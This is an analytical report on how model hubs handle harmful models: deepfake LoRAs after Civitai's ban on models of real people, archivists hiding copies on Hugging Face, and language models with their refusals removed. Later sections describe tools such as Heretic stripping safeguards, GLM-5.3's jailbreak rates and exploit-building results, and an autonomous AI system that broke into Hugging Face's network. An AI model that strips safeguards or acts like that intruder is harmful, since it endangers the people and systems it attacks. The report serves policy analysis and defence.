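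AlphaFold 3 is only an indirect guide to how gates would work for tools that design new proteins or genomes. It predicts structures, and its restrictions also protect a commercial interest, since Google DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs develops drugs with the technology. Google DeepMind gave no figures on refusals with the release. But the case shows how quickly a gate can become ineffective when other people can build a substitute. Also in November 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy, under the permissive MIT license. Anyone Google DeepMind refused could use Boltz-1 instead, without a leak of AlphaFold 3.

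### Making gates follow the copies

Hugging Face could close part of the gap by automatically gating derivatives of gated models. If Meta gated Llama, the hub would also gate bartowski's copies and anything made from them. How well this worked would depend on whether the hub could recognize the copies.

| Type of copy | How the hub could recognize it |
|---|---|
| Made with the hub's duplication tool | The page already names the source |
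| The same files, uploaded again | The files are identical, so a checksum (a short code computed from a file's contents) would match |
| A fine-tuned or quantized version with a named parent | The family tree shows the link |
| An altered version with no named parent | The hub would have to compare the weights, or the developer would need to have planted a fingerprint |
| A copy on another site or a torrent | The hub can't gate it |

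Hugging Face could cover the first three types, which include the copies of Llama 3.1 described above, with little new technology. But the third type depends on uploaders naming the parent model honestly. Most currently have no reason to hide it, since naming a famous model helps people find theirs. If naming the parent triggered a gate, some uploaders would leave the parent field blank, and the hub would lose information that helps it trace families of models.

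The hub would also have to decide who approves the requests. If Meta's manual decisions applied to every descendant, Meta could stop a person from downloading models that other developers had modified. Those developers could reasonably object, since they own their modifications under the Llama 3.1 agreement. A merged model might have several gated parents, and its users would then need permission from each parent's owner. Delays like those on the forum could affect thousands of derivatives as well as a few official pages.

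An automatic gate on each derivative would be easier to justify. It would show the original terms and release the files at once to anyone who clicked to accept them. This would restore the record of agreement that copying now removes, which a developer needs to enforce a use restriction as a contract. It would hardly delay a fraudster, though, and it would add a login to many harmless downloads. The hub would also have to exempt derivatives of models released under Apache 2.0 or a similar license. Otherwise it would override the developer's permission to share the model freely.

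## What happened when Civitai banned models of real people?

Hubs that delete models face the same problem as developers that gate them, because other people may already have copies. The best-documented test of deletion is Civitai's decision in May 2025 to remove every model of a real person. Researchers had counted those models a few months earlier, and journalists and several academic teams have since looked for what was left.

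### Before the ban

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, collected the records of every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four in five were LoRAs. Uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024. Uploads had jumped that August, when a new open image model, Flux, came out.

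The "celebrity" label was used loosely. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared a single model, while one uploader had shared 975.

Wagner and Cetinic (2025) found a similar total in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*. Of the 221,304 Civitai items they surveyed, 33,804 (15%) carried a flag for the likeness of a real person. They also note that the site ran a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models.

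Neither count measures what people did with the files. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, and the tags are a poor guide to how the models were used. Nearly 5,000 of the models had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw". Civitai's rules at the time probably kept the last two numbers low. The site prohibited sexual or suggestive pictures of real people but not the models that could make them, so a LoRA of an actress could stay up as long as its sample images followed the rule. Uploaders had good reason not to state a model's purpose, though some wrote in the description that they had trained the model on pornographic pictures.

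Civitai seemed able to enforce a rule against models when it had one. It banned realistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model designed to produce them.

The same team hand-labeled 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models, excluding those with very few downloads. They found 1,884 deepfake models on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face, so Hugging Face already hosted some of these models before the ban, but it was a minor source.

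### Bounties

In October 2023 Civitai introduced "bounties", which let users describe a model or image they wanted and offer a reward for it in Buzz, the site's currency (1,000 Buzz to the dollar). According to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People*, at least one early bounty was for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online.

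Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties from the feature's launch to January 2025. They identified 323 requests for deepfakes, 289 of women and 31 of men. Only 24 of the 323 were classified as openly sexual, which is probably an undercount because the AI model that sorted the requests rejected the most explicit pictures and classified those bounties by their text. Most of the 4,847 bounties were for a LoRA, which the winner could share and anyone could reuse. Rewards averaged $5 to $6.

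Civitai first tried a narrower ban, prohibiting bounties for real people in August 2024. Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued, and some were still on the site when they wrote their paper. They don't give separate counts for the months before and after the rule, so the number of requests may still have fallen. An older safeguard, a notice saying that only non-sexual, non-commercial images of the person were allowed, also had gaps. It appeared on 86% of the non-sexual deepfake requests but on only 14 of the 24 sexual ones.

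### The payment dispute

Civitai made its larger changes when card payment companies objected to its content. On 23 April 2025, the site banned content depicting incest and some fetishes, stopped people from earning money with content showing real people, and made that content harder to find, 404 Media reported. Civitai still lost its card processor, and from 23 May users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

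Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced the full ban. Civitai would remove all models and images of real people, whether famous or private, even if the content was innocent. The ban also covered fan art of Indiana Jones if it looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to complete the change that week.

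The announcement also cited the European Union's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, an American law on sexual images shared without consent that the president had signed a few days before. Those laws may have made the payment companies more nervous, but they don't explain the scope of the ban well. A law about sexual images doesn't require a site to delete non-sexual depictions of actors such as Harrison Ford. Payment companies had more immediate power over Civitai because they could cut off its income within days.

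Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data Wagner and Cetinic shared with 404 Media. The December count was lower, at 34,439, but five more months of uploads would account for much of the difference, and some models of real people presumably never had the "Celebrity" tag. 404 Media expected the ban to "significantly hamper" the making of non-consensual AI pornography, "at least temporarily".

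Pornographic models that didn't depict real people stayed on the site. Wang and colleagues collected models that at least one large hub would restrict and found 10,678 on Civitai, most of them sexual. Uploaders added 451 of those in April 2025 and 446 in May, so the new rules hardly affected the supply. Anyone who had saved a LoRA of someone's face could still download a pornographic model from Civitai and combine the two. Civitai said it hoped to bring back models of people who had verifiably consented.

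Many users moved their models to Tensor.Art, a similar hub, as 404 Media (2025) reported. But in July 2025 Tensor.Art "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models, also under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. The same companies could pressure both hubs because both needed to take money from users, but they have much less influence over a site that charges nothing.

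### Five thousand copies on Hugging Face

Some users started saving the models before the ban. 404 Media reported that they began organizing in a channel on the chat service Discord in early May, when Civitai first said that payment companies were forcing it to change its rules. The work sped up after Civitai announced the ban. Civitai had promised uploaders continued access to their files for a short period. By July the channel had hundreds of members, who were using a program to copy Civitai models to Hugging Face in batches.

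The archivists gave the copies names like "LORA" or "Test model", so a search for an actress on Hugging Face wouldn't find them and a moderator reading the page wouldn't spot them. They built a separate search site to connect the copies to their subjects. A visitor could enter a model's old name, old address or checksum and get a description, sample pictures and links to the copies.

The reporter ran the researchers' list of deleted models through that site and found copies of more than 5,000 on Hugging Face, roughly one in ten of the models that Civitai had deleted.

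Hugging Face could have used the list in the same way. Renaming a model doesn't change its checksum, so a hub that has the checksums of 50,000 banned files can search its own files for exact copies. Nobody would have had to judge what each model was for, but Hugging Face's policy on non-sexual models of real people was unclear, so it would first have had to decide to remove them. Two of the copies depicted Vladimir Putin, and someone might well have wanted those for satire.

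### Slow removals

The copies were still up more than a week after 404 Media's article, when Transformer looked at some of the worst. One model made sexual images of a teenage-looking version of an actress. It had been on Hugging Face for almost five months, since before Civitai's ban. Most of the other material seemed to come from the archiving effort. A few accounts had uploaded much of it, and one mentioned the archive project in its profile.

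Transformer sent Hugging Face links to everything it had reviewed. The company removed some of the models but left others, including a video model of the same actress whose description mentioned a dress from a film she made at 15. It didn't ban the main uploaders, and a brief further search of their accounts found many more deepfake models. A spokesperson said that the team was always working to identify content that broke the rules and asked people to report what they found. She didn't answer when asked whether the company was looking for such models itself.

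Transformer checked again the following June. *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* describes an account with more than a dozen LoRAs for making fake nudes of people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and one of the country's top judges. None of the LoRAs had an age check. Their file names showed that the uploader meant them for use with a pornographic model, which puts them clearly within Hugging Face's ban on sexual content made without consent.

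Hugging Face had made some progress. The model of the teenage-looking actress was gone, and the accounts from the 2025 investigation had lost some or all of their content, though most of the accounts still existed. Transformer doesn't say whether the political LoRAs had ever been on Civitai. It also gives no new total, so it is unclear how many of the 5,000 copies remained. Still, journalists found plain violations in both investigations, nearly a year apart, on a site that relied mainly on reports.

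### CivArchive

CivArchive links to surviving copies of deleted models, so people can find them without searching Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues found no content policy or takedown procedure on CivArchive, and its guide for contributors sets no limit on what they may list.

The CivArchive pages that Wang and colleagues collected named an average of 1.84 sources each. About 69% of the pages gave a direct download link, and the rest linked only to model pages on other hubs. The guide recommends Hugging Face for storing the files. Wang and colleagues followed the Hugging Face links and found 3,820 different files in 942 repositories, which belonged to 424 accounts. A third of the repositories held more than 100 model files each. Two held the same 9,982 files, just under Hugging Face's limit for one folder, so the files would have stayed available if either repository had been deleted.

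This arrangement makes the archive hard to remove but gives Hugging Face a good deal of power over it. The company can't take down CivArchive's pages, but it can delete the files behind many of them, and 424 accounts are few enough for people to review by hand. SeaArt, another hub that archives models, already keeps copies on its own servers. CivArchive's archivists could also move to other storage, but they would have to pay for it or find another host willing to take the files.

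CivArchive grew suddenly in the spring of 2025. More of the models in the study date from April than from any other month, and 62% of those were on CivArchive. Most of the CivArchive entries came from Civitai on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. This was a month before the ban on real people, so the ban can't have caused it. The timing suggests that people were saving models they expected to lose. One person with a script could have copied everything in a day, so the growth doesn't show that thousands of uploaders each decided to leave.

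Four model makers who disliked being copied added a long string of politically sensitive Chinese phrases to the descriptions of 12 models. Anyone who copied the text to a strictly censored site might trigger its filters, and the odd wording made copies easy to find with a search engine.

### How much is copied

The study's broadest result is that 40.76% of its 23,947 models were "mirrored" across hubs. Wang and colleagues collected the models through the end of May 2026 by searching eight hubs for 99 words such as "nudify" and "weapon", then used GPT-5 to read each model's page and sort the models by advertised use. GPT-5's classifications were correct for 90% of a sample that two people checked.

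A model counted as mirrored if its own page said it came from somewhere else. Adding up the labels for each hub shows where the 40.76% comes from:

| Hub | Models in the study | Labeled as copies |
|---|---|---|
| CivArchive | 8,318 | 8,318 |
| SeaArt | 806 | 750 |
| TensorArt | 781 | 305 |
| LiblibAI | 1,708 | 387 |
| Civitai, Hugging Face, Shakker and ModelScope | 12,334 | None |
| Total | 23,947 | 9,760 |

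In the study, 40.76% of model pages are copies. This includes CivArchive, where every entry is a copy because the site lists only models from elsewhere. Without CivArchive, the share falls to 9.2%, but that is too low because Hugging Face holds thousands of copies that aren't labeled as copies. The study also counts a Civitai model and its CivArchive entry as two models, so the 40.76% doesn't measure how many of Civitai's models people have copied, which would be more useful to know.

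The study's other well-known figure, 11.99%, refers to 997 of the 8,318 models on CivArchive. These 997 had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through the archive. They make up about 4% of all 23,947 models. Wang and colleagues call them banned, though uploaders can also delete their own models.

Most of these models have little to do with deepfakes, because the study's definition of harm includes lawful pornography and many copyrighted cartoon characters. Only 935 of them, or 4%, advertised a real person's likeness. Comparing that number with the 34,439 from 2024 doesn't show that the ban removed nearly all such models, because the two studies counted differently. Hawkins and colleagues counted everything with a particular tag, while Wang and colleagues counted what 99 search terms turned up, a method that would miss a LoRA renamed "Test model".

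### What people shared on 4chan

Two studies looked at people who make or want sexual deepfakes on 4chan, an anonymous message board. For *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 41 days of posts between January and March 2026 from a board where users ask others to make sexual images. They gathered 4,216 working links to models from the posts and from guides that users recommended. Of these models, 1,451 were openly pornographic, and 864 of those were LoRAs of particular people, nearly all of them women.

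One archive, which Cui and colleagues chose not to name, was the source for 98.7% of the pornographic models. Some 63.0% of the models shared through it had been deleted from their original hub at least once but were still available from another link. Nearly all had started on Hugging Face or Civitai. Takedowns therefore often failed to stop this group of users from getting the models. Cui and colleagues didn't separate deletions under Civitai's ban from other deletions.

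The same data suggest that a ban on models of real people covers a shrinking part of the problem. Non-celebrities were the subjects of 56% of the sexual images and videos that Cui and colleagues identified. Earlier research on marketplaces and hubs put the share at about 5%, but suppliers there choose whom to depict, which may explain part of the difference. Technology probably explains some of it too, because a LoRA needs about 20 photographs, while newer video models and browser tools that undress people can work from one. A man who wants fake nudes of a classmate was never likely to find a model of her on Civitai, and he no longer needs to train one.

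The second study, *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 282,154 posts made between 9 June and 21 November 2025, the months just after the ban, in a long-running deepfake thread on another 4chan board. Mentions of LoRAs, models, file-sharing services and other tools rose briefly in July and August, about two months after Civitai's ban. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that people who used to find models on Civitai may have moved to the forum.

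That is possible, but the data begin 18 days after the ban, so there is no earlier period to compare with. Other events also fit the dates. Tensor.Art restricted its celebrity models in July, and 404 Media published its article about the copies on Hugging Face the same month. The figure also counts every mention of a tool, including advice and complaints, not just requests.

Individual posts show that the models were still around after the ban, but people had to know whom to ask. In July one user complained that people had to make new celebrity LoRAs privately now that Civitai had banned them, and that he couldn't find any for two of the women he wanted. Another directed a newcomer to a maker who shared LoRAs only by torrent. The guides that regulars recommended included torrent links to 156 LoRAs of 141 famous women, though many of those guides later went offline.

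People who couldn't make the images themselves mostly got no help. Users posted 17,702 requests for images, and Medeiros and colleagues matched only 62 to a reply that supplied one. Their software missed some replies, so the true number is higher, and the number before the ban is unknown. Some users learned to make images instead. Among regulars who posted under a name, 71 started making images during the study, and 40 of those had first exchanged posts with someone who taught others or shared tools.

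### Counting only what survived

Cui and colleagues started with working links, and Wang and colleagues started with pages on an archive to get their 11.99% figure. Both methods miss any model that disappeared completely, so neither can measure how often deletion works.

Suppose that forum users share 1,000 working links, and 630 of them lead to models that a hub once deleted. The result of a survey of these links would be 63%, however many models the hub deleted in all. If it deleted 700, its takedowns achieved very little, but if it deleted 50,000, almost 99% of them never turned up on the forum.

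404 Media's count is more informative because it began with the list of deleted models. Its result, about one in ten, was a minimum because the archivists were still uploading at the time and the count left out copies on other hubs, in torrents and on private computers. It also counted every model equally, although some were much more popular than others. In Hawkins and colleagues' data, the 100 most popular celebrity models, 0.3% of the total, accounted for almost 10% of downloads. If the archivists saved popular models first, the 5,000 copies could have met far more than a tenth of the demand.

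Users who gave up are even harder to count than models that vanished. Someone who searched Civitai for a model of an actress in June 2025, found nothing and lost interest wouldn't appear on 4chan or CivArchive. The people who appear there kept looking, and they may be responsible for much of the harm, but they are a poor guide to how a ban affects everyone else.

Researchers could answer the question about models by checking the checksums in Wagner and Cetinic's list against every large hub and known torrent each month and recording when copies appeared and disappeared. Exact matching would miss altered files, but it would give a survival rate for the rest. Hugging Face could add download counts for each copy. Comparing those counts with the old Civitai downloads would show how much of the traffic had moved to Hugging Face.

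Measuring the ban's effect on casual users would require records from before it took effect. Civitai could count the accounts that had regularly downloaded models of real people, how many of them searched for such models after the ban, and how many then stopped visiting, but it couldn't see where those people went. A survey of the same users before and after a ban could show that. To learn whether fewer people made fakes, researchers would also have to compare the number of new images of women whose likeness models were removed with the number for women whose likeness models remained available. A study of deepfake pornography after regulatory and platform shocks comes closer to that design.

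## What do hubs do about language models with their safeguards removed?

Hugging Face hosts thousands of safeguard-removed language models and has no rule against them as such. Developers usually train a language model to refuse requests for help with, say, a bomb or a computer virus, but anyone who has the weights can remove those refusals. Uploaders often label the resulting models "uncensored" or "abliterated". Hugging Face has a harder job with these models than Civitai had with models of real people, because Civitai could clearly describe what it was banning.

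### How many there are

The fullest count of these models comes from *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a September 2026 study by the research company 10a Labs. The team searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and checked every upload from 15 prolific accounts. They found 17,727 candidates from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 rejected 30% of these as irrelevant, leaving 12,360.

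| Type | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original safeguard-removed models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown. The keyword search would also miss any model whose page used none of the terms. Running every model would give a better answer but take far too long. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the installation time at ten minutes or more per model. At that rate, one computer would have needed over 13 years just to install the 700,000 language models that Hugging Face hosted in June 2024.

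Earlier counts vary. Lin and colleagues used machine learning to identify 11,000 safeguard-removed models. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) found 8,608, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, according to 10a Labs, so a model labeled "uncensored" can still refuse some requests. Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) reports more than 6,500 in July 2026, based on the site's own tags. These counts used different methods and may treat copies differently, so they don't show a trend. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives a better sign of growth. It reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, up from about 600 in 2024.

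The 10a Labs data also show a sharp rise in uploads of original safeguard-removed models, from about 89 a month until November 2025 to about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. 10a Labs attributes the rise to Heretic, the program whose developers received a legal notice from Meta, because it automated the removal of safeguards. Heretic accounted for 132 originals in November, its first month in the data, and for 54% of new ones in early 2026. That leaves roughly 150 a month made by other or unidentified means, still well above the earlier rate of 89, so automation probably explains most of the rise but not all.

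### The apps, and Ollama's part in spreading the models

10a Labs also searched GitHub for programs that use or recommend safeguard-removed models, and found 1,643. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious. That category covers programs for hacking, fraud and writing malware, but also programs for content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could mean many things. Only nine were dedicated malware generators. The team classed the other 75% as ambiguous because they could serve good or bad purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of the total.

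A program's description doesn't show whether anyone has used it to do harm. Most of these programs seem to have few users. GitHub users star projects they like, and the 1,643 programs had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. A popular project can have tens of thousands. Low star counts don't rule out misuse, though, because a fraudster needs only one working program and has no reason to star it.

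Many of the malicious ones may comply with GitHub's general rules on hacking. GitHub forbids content that directly supports an active attack or malware campaign and has no legitimate use. A chatbot that offers to write malware but hasn't yet been used in an attack could fall outside that rule.

Ollama's app and catalogue appear to matter a lot to the people who build these programs. In the 10a Labs sample, 43% of the programs mentioned Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Dolphin, a family of models with their safeguards removed, was used in 30% of the programs. 10a Labs thinks this is mainly because Dolphin is in Ollama's catalogue, so a programmer can add it with one command. New programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and the growth began to accelerate months before Heretic came out.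 10a Labs concludes that programmers respond more to how easily they can install a model than to how many models exist.

That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Ollama can also run files from Hugging Face, so a program that mentions Ollama may not use its catalogue. People also started many more AI projects of every kind in those years. Still, Ollama's catalogue is short, and the company could easily drop Dolphin from it. Programmers would then have to find the model elsewhere, which would be a small obstacle for most.

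Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a version of Dolphin from Dolphin's creator. Other users had republished it 73 times on Hugging Face. Even if Hugging Face deleted all those copies, Venice.ai's customers could still use the model through the company's own service.

### Copies, and the three accounts that make half of them

10a Labs concludes that removing an original model does little to reduce its availability, because other accounts have already compressed and republished it. The data include 2.4 compressed copies for every original.

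The number of copies per original varies widely. One account, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, and other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of them, or more than nine per original. Without that account, the average falls to 1.9. A takedown could still work for originals with no copies, but the study doesn't report how many there are.

A more serious problem with the conclusion is that all 8,164 copies were on Hugging Face. The company's moderators could find them by searching, as the researchers did, and delete them all. The count shows what happens if Hugging Face removes only one page. If it removed the copies too, the model's survival would depend on copies in Ollama's catalogue, on Chinese hubs, in torrents and on private computers, which 10a Labs didn't count.

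The study's figures suggest that Hugging Face could start with the accounts that make compressed copies. More than 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and 61% of those accounts published just one, so a moderator would have to deal with hundreds of people. Compression is much more concentrated, and 10a Labs calls it the "narrowest point" in the chain. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. Of these, mradermacher made 2,905, Triangle104 made 936, and an account affiliated with mradermacher made 364.

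Deleting those 4,205 copies would be quick, and it would inconvenience people who can't compress a model themselves. But the effect might not last if the originals stayed up, because someone else could compress them again, and mradermacher's process is already partly automated and takes requests from the public. Closing the accounts would also remove a lot of harmless work. The third account has more than 26,000 models, and the 364 at issue would be about 1.4% of them. (The study also gives the share as 6%, which doesn't match its own counts.) It would make more sense to delete the copies along with their originals, and to tell the accounts not to make more.

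Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, which provides something close to a test of takedowns. The study gives no reason for the disappearance, and neither Hugging Face nor the account's owner appears to have explained it publicly, so it is unclear whether the company closed the account or the owner left. 10a Labs states that copies of the 936 models persist elsewhere, but does not report checking. Someone with the list could look for another compressed copy of each original and see whether its downloads rose after Triangle104 disappeared. That would be far better evidence about takedowns than the average number of copies.

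### The hacking model that Hugging Face removed

Hugging Face's content policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, forbids malicious code and content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". It doesn't list the removal of safeguards among its prohibitions. According to ConductAtlas' automated summary of the August 2026 text, uploaders must take steps to reduce risk before they upload anything. Someone who deliberately removes a model's refusals seems to be doing the opposite, but Hugging Face evidently doesn't treat every such model as a violation.

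GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), put the policy under strain in autumn 2026. Z.ai had said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of further safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then released them under the MIT license, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. That license allows people to remove the model's refusals and republish it, so Hugging Face can't cite the license as it did against the singing Xi Jinping model, and has to rely on its own policy.

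In early October Hugging Face removed a GLM-5.3 derivative whose name advertised that it was "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had another GLM-5.3 derivative on the site. Its name didn't mention offensive hacking, and visitors had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader claimed that this model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and not others.

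The name is the obvious explanation for the removal, because the policy depends on what someone "designed" a model for, and the model's page stated that. But the name doesn't explain why other models with equally plain descriptions stayed up. A different account offered a GLM-5.3 derivative described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", whose makers claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Perhaps people had reported only the first model. The removal can't have made much difference to a hacker, who could download a similar model from the same person.

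Uploaders can also easily evade a rule about design. They can remove a model's refusals, say nothing about hacking and let visitors work out that the model can be used for it.

### What GLM-5.3 can do

On 29 September 2026, the American company Anthropic published its own tests comparing GLM-5.3 with its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected security teams because of its hacking ability. In the tests, both models had to build exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in software to attack it. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the results.

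| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits for known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full control over how an open-source program runs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, scored zero on the second test. In a separate trial, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and built a web page that used them together and could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

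Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, though they accept that it also helps defenders. According to Vonk, altered versions of the model were online within days of its release.

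Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, as Vonk points out, because GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor and Anthropic doesn't publish its own weights. CAISI, a US government testing center, was more measured. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. The British government's AI Security Institute found a similar gap for slightly older models. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

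GLM-5.3 is also much harder to run than most models on Hugging Face. It has 320 billion parameters, and even a four-bit quantized copy takes up about 160 gigabytes, so an attacker would probably have to rent computers to use it. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted on 6 October, more than a month after the release, that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of a public link is only some reassurance, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time.

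### For and against hosting them

Several security experts want limits on how easily people can get these models. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering finished models to everyone is a different matter. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called them "certainly problematic". Terrorism researchers have similar worries, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* reports an "almost complete absence of guardrails" in the abliterated models it covers.

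Woodward's distinction is stronger for large models than for small ones. Heretic can alter a small model on an ordinary computer, so a person who can't find a ready-made version loses little time. Altering a model the size of GLM-5.3 takes data-center hardware, so downloading an already altered version would save an attacker significant money and effort.

Evidence of harm from these models is mostly anecdotal. NPR describes a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a New York building. On a crime forum, someone who wanted AI help with scam calls got a recommendation for Heretic. Neither case shows that an attack or fraud followed, or that the person downloaded a model from Hugging Face.

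Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, regards models' refusals as censorship. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI may discuss, and that letting only the powerful have unrestricted models would "lock in power structures forever". His argument has some force, since companies do train models to refuse harmless requests, and users have no say in where the limits are. But it is a better argument for letting people alter models on their own computers than for obliging Hugging Face to distribute the results. Weidmann is also working to keep Heretic available if hubs take such models down.

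Other people want models that don't refuse requests so they can use them for work. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, told NPR that police could use one to simulate an attack. Security researchers need to study malicious code and sometimes write it. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove refusals, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

A commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and recommends that governments concentrate on strengthening computer security instead. That may be the right priority for governments, but hubs still have to decide whether to host a model advertised for ransomware.

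### What Hugging Face learned from its own breach

Hugging Face has itself needed a model that wouldn't refuse. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's internal network. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), investigators wanted to use AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading commercial models, but the requests contained many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

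The incident is good evidence that defenders benefit from a capable open model they can run themselves. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published on Hugging Face four days later, urges security teams to prepare one in advance. But the incident is weak evidence for hosting models with their safeguards removed, because the investigators used Z.ai's standard release of GLM-5.2. Its safeguards may have been unusually loose, since CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had described its performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". Asking a model to read an attack log is also a milder request than asking it to write an attack. A team that has to build working exploits to test its own network might well need a model that refuses less often, and the July case doesn't show whether it would.

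Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". The attack also doesn't show what criminals do with models whose safeguards have been removed. Hugging Face didn't yet know what had powered the intruder, but it turned out to be OpenAI's models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*).

Defenders may have another option. OpenAI and Anthropic let organizations register for access to the models that are best at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This is less useful to a small team that discovers a break-in before it has registered, or to one that can't send its logs to another company.

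### A rule based on capability

Hugging Face could base its rule on what a model can do as well as on how the uploader describes it. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of the repositories held models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on laptops. GLM-5.3 is at least 40 times larger. The company could leave most small models alone and review every derivative of the few models that testers such as CAISI find unusually good at hacking. Its clause on new risks would allow this, and moderators could use its family trees to find any derivative whose uploader had named the parent.

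Such a rule would spare most hobbyists, and security teams could apply for access to the restricted models. But Hugging Face would also have to decide what to do about the original GLM-5.3. Simple techniques defeated that model's safeguards in most of Anthropic's tests, so if Hugging Face deleted only the derivatives, a hacker could still download a model nearly as useful from Z.ai's official page.

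## What can a hub control when it runs the model itself?

When someone downloads GLM-5.3, Hugging Face sends them the files and has no further part in what they do with them. A model used through Spaces usually runs on Hugging Face's computers, and the visitor receives only the result. The company can therefore act on individual requests as well as on the model. If it switches off a Space, that tool stops working for everyone at once.

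### How a Space works

A Space is a program with a web page. According to Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview*, the author uploads the code and chooses how to build the page. Many authors use Gradio, an open-source framework for AI demos that Hugging Face has owned since 2021. Whenever the author changes the code, Hugging Face rebuilds and restarts the Space.

Suppose a man opens an image-editing Space, uploads a photograph of a colleague and types what he wants changed. The Space's code passes both to a model, which needs a graphics processor. Hugging Face lends processors to many Spaces for free through its ZeroGPU service. According to Hugging Face's *Spaces ZeroGPU*, a Space's author marks the part of the code that needs a processor, and the service assigns one each time a visitor triggers that part and takes it back when the job is done. The Space then sends the finished picture to the man's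 browser.

A filter could check his request or the photograph before the model runs, and another could check the finished picture and withhold it. Hugging Face could also refuse the Space a processor or take it offline, as its staff have done after complaints.

Spaces suit people who have no skill or equipment. A ZeroGPU job gets 48 gigabytes of graphics memory by default, more than a home graphics card usually has. Visitors who haven't logged in get two minutes of processor time a day, enough for six pictures if an edit takes 20 seconds. Free accounts get five minutes and paying subscribers get 40. Hugging Face could end anonymous use by requiring a login, which would leave a record of the account, though that account might be a throwaway.

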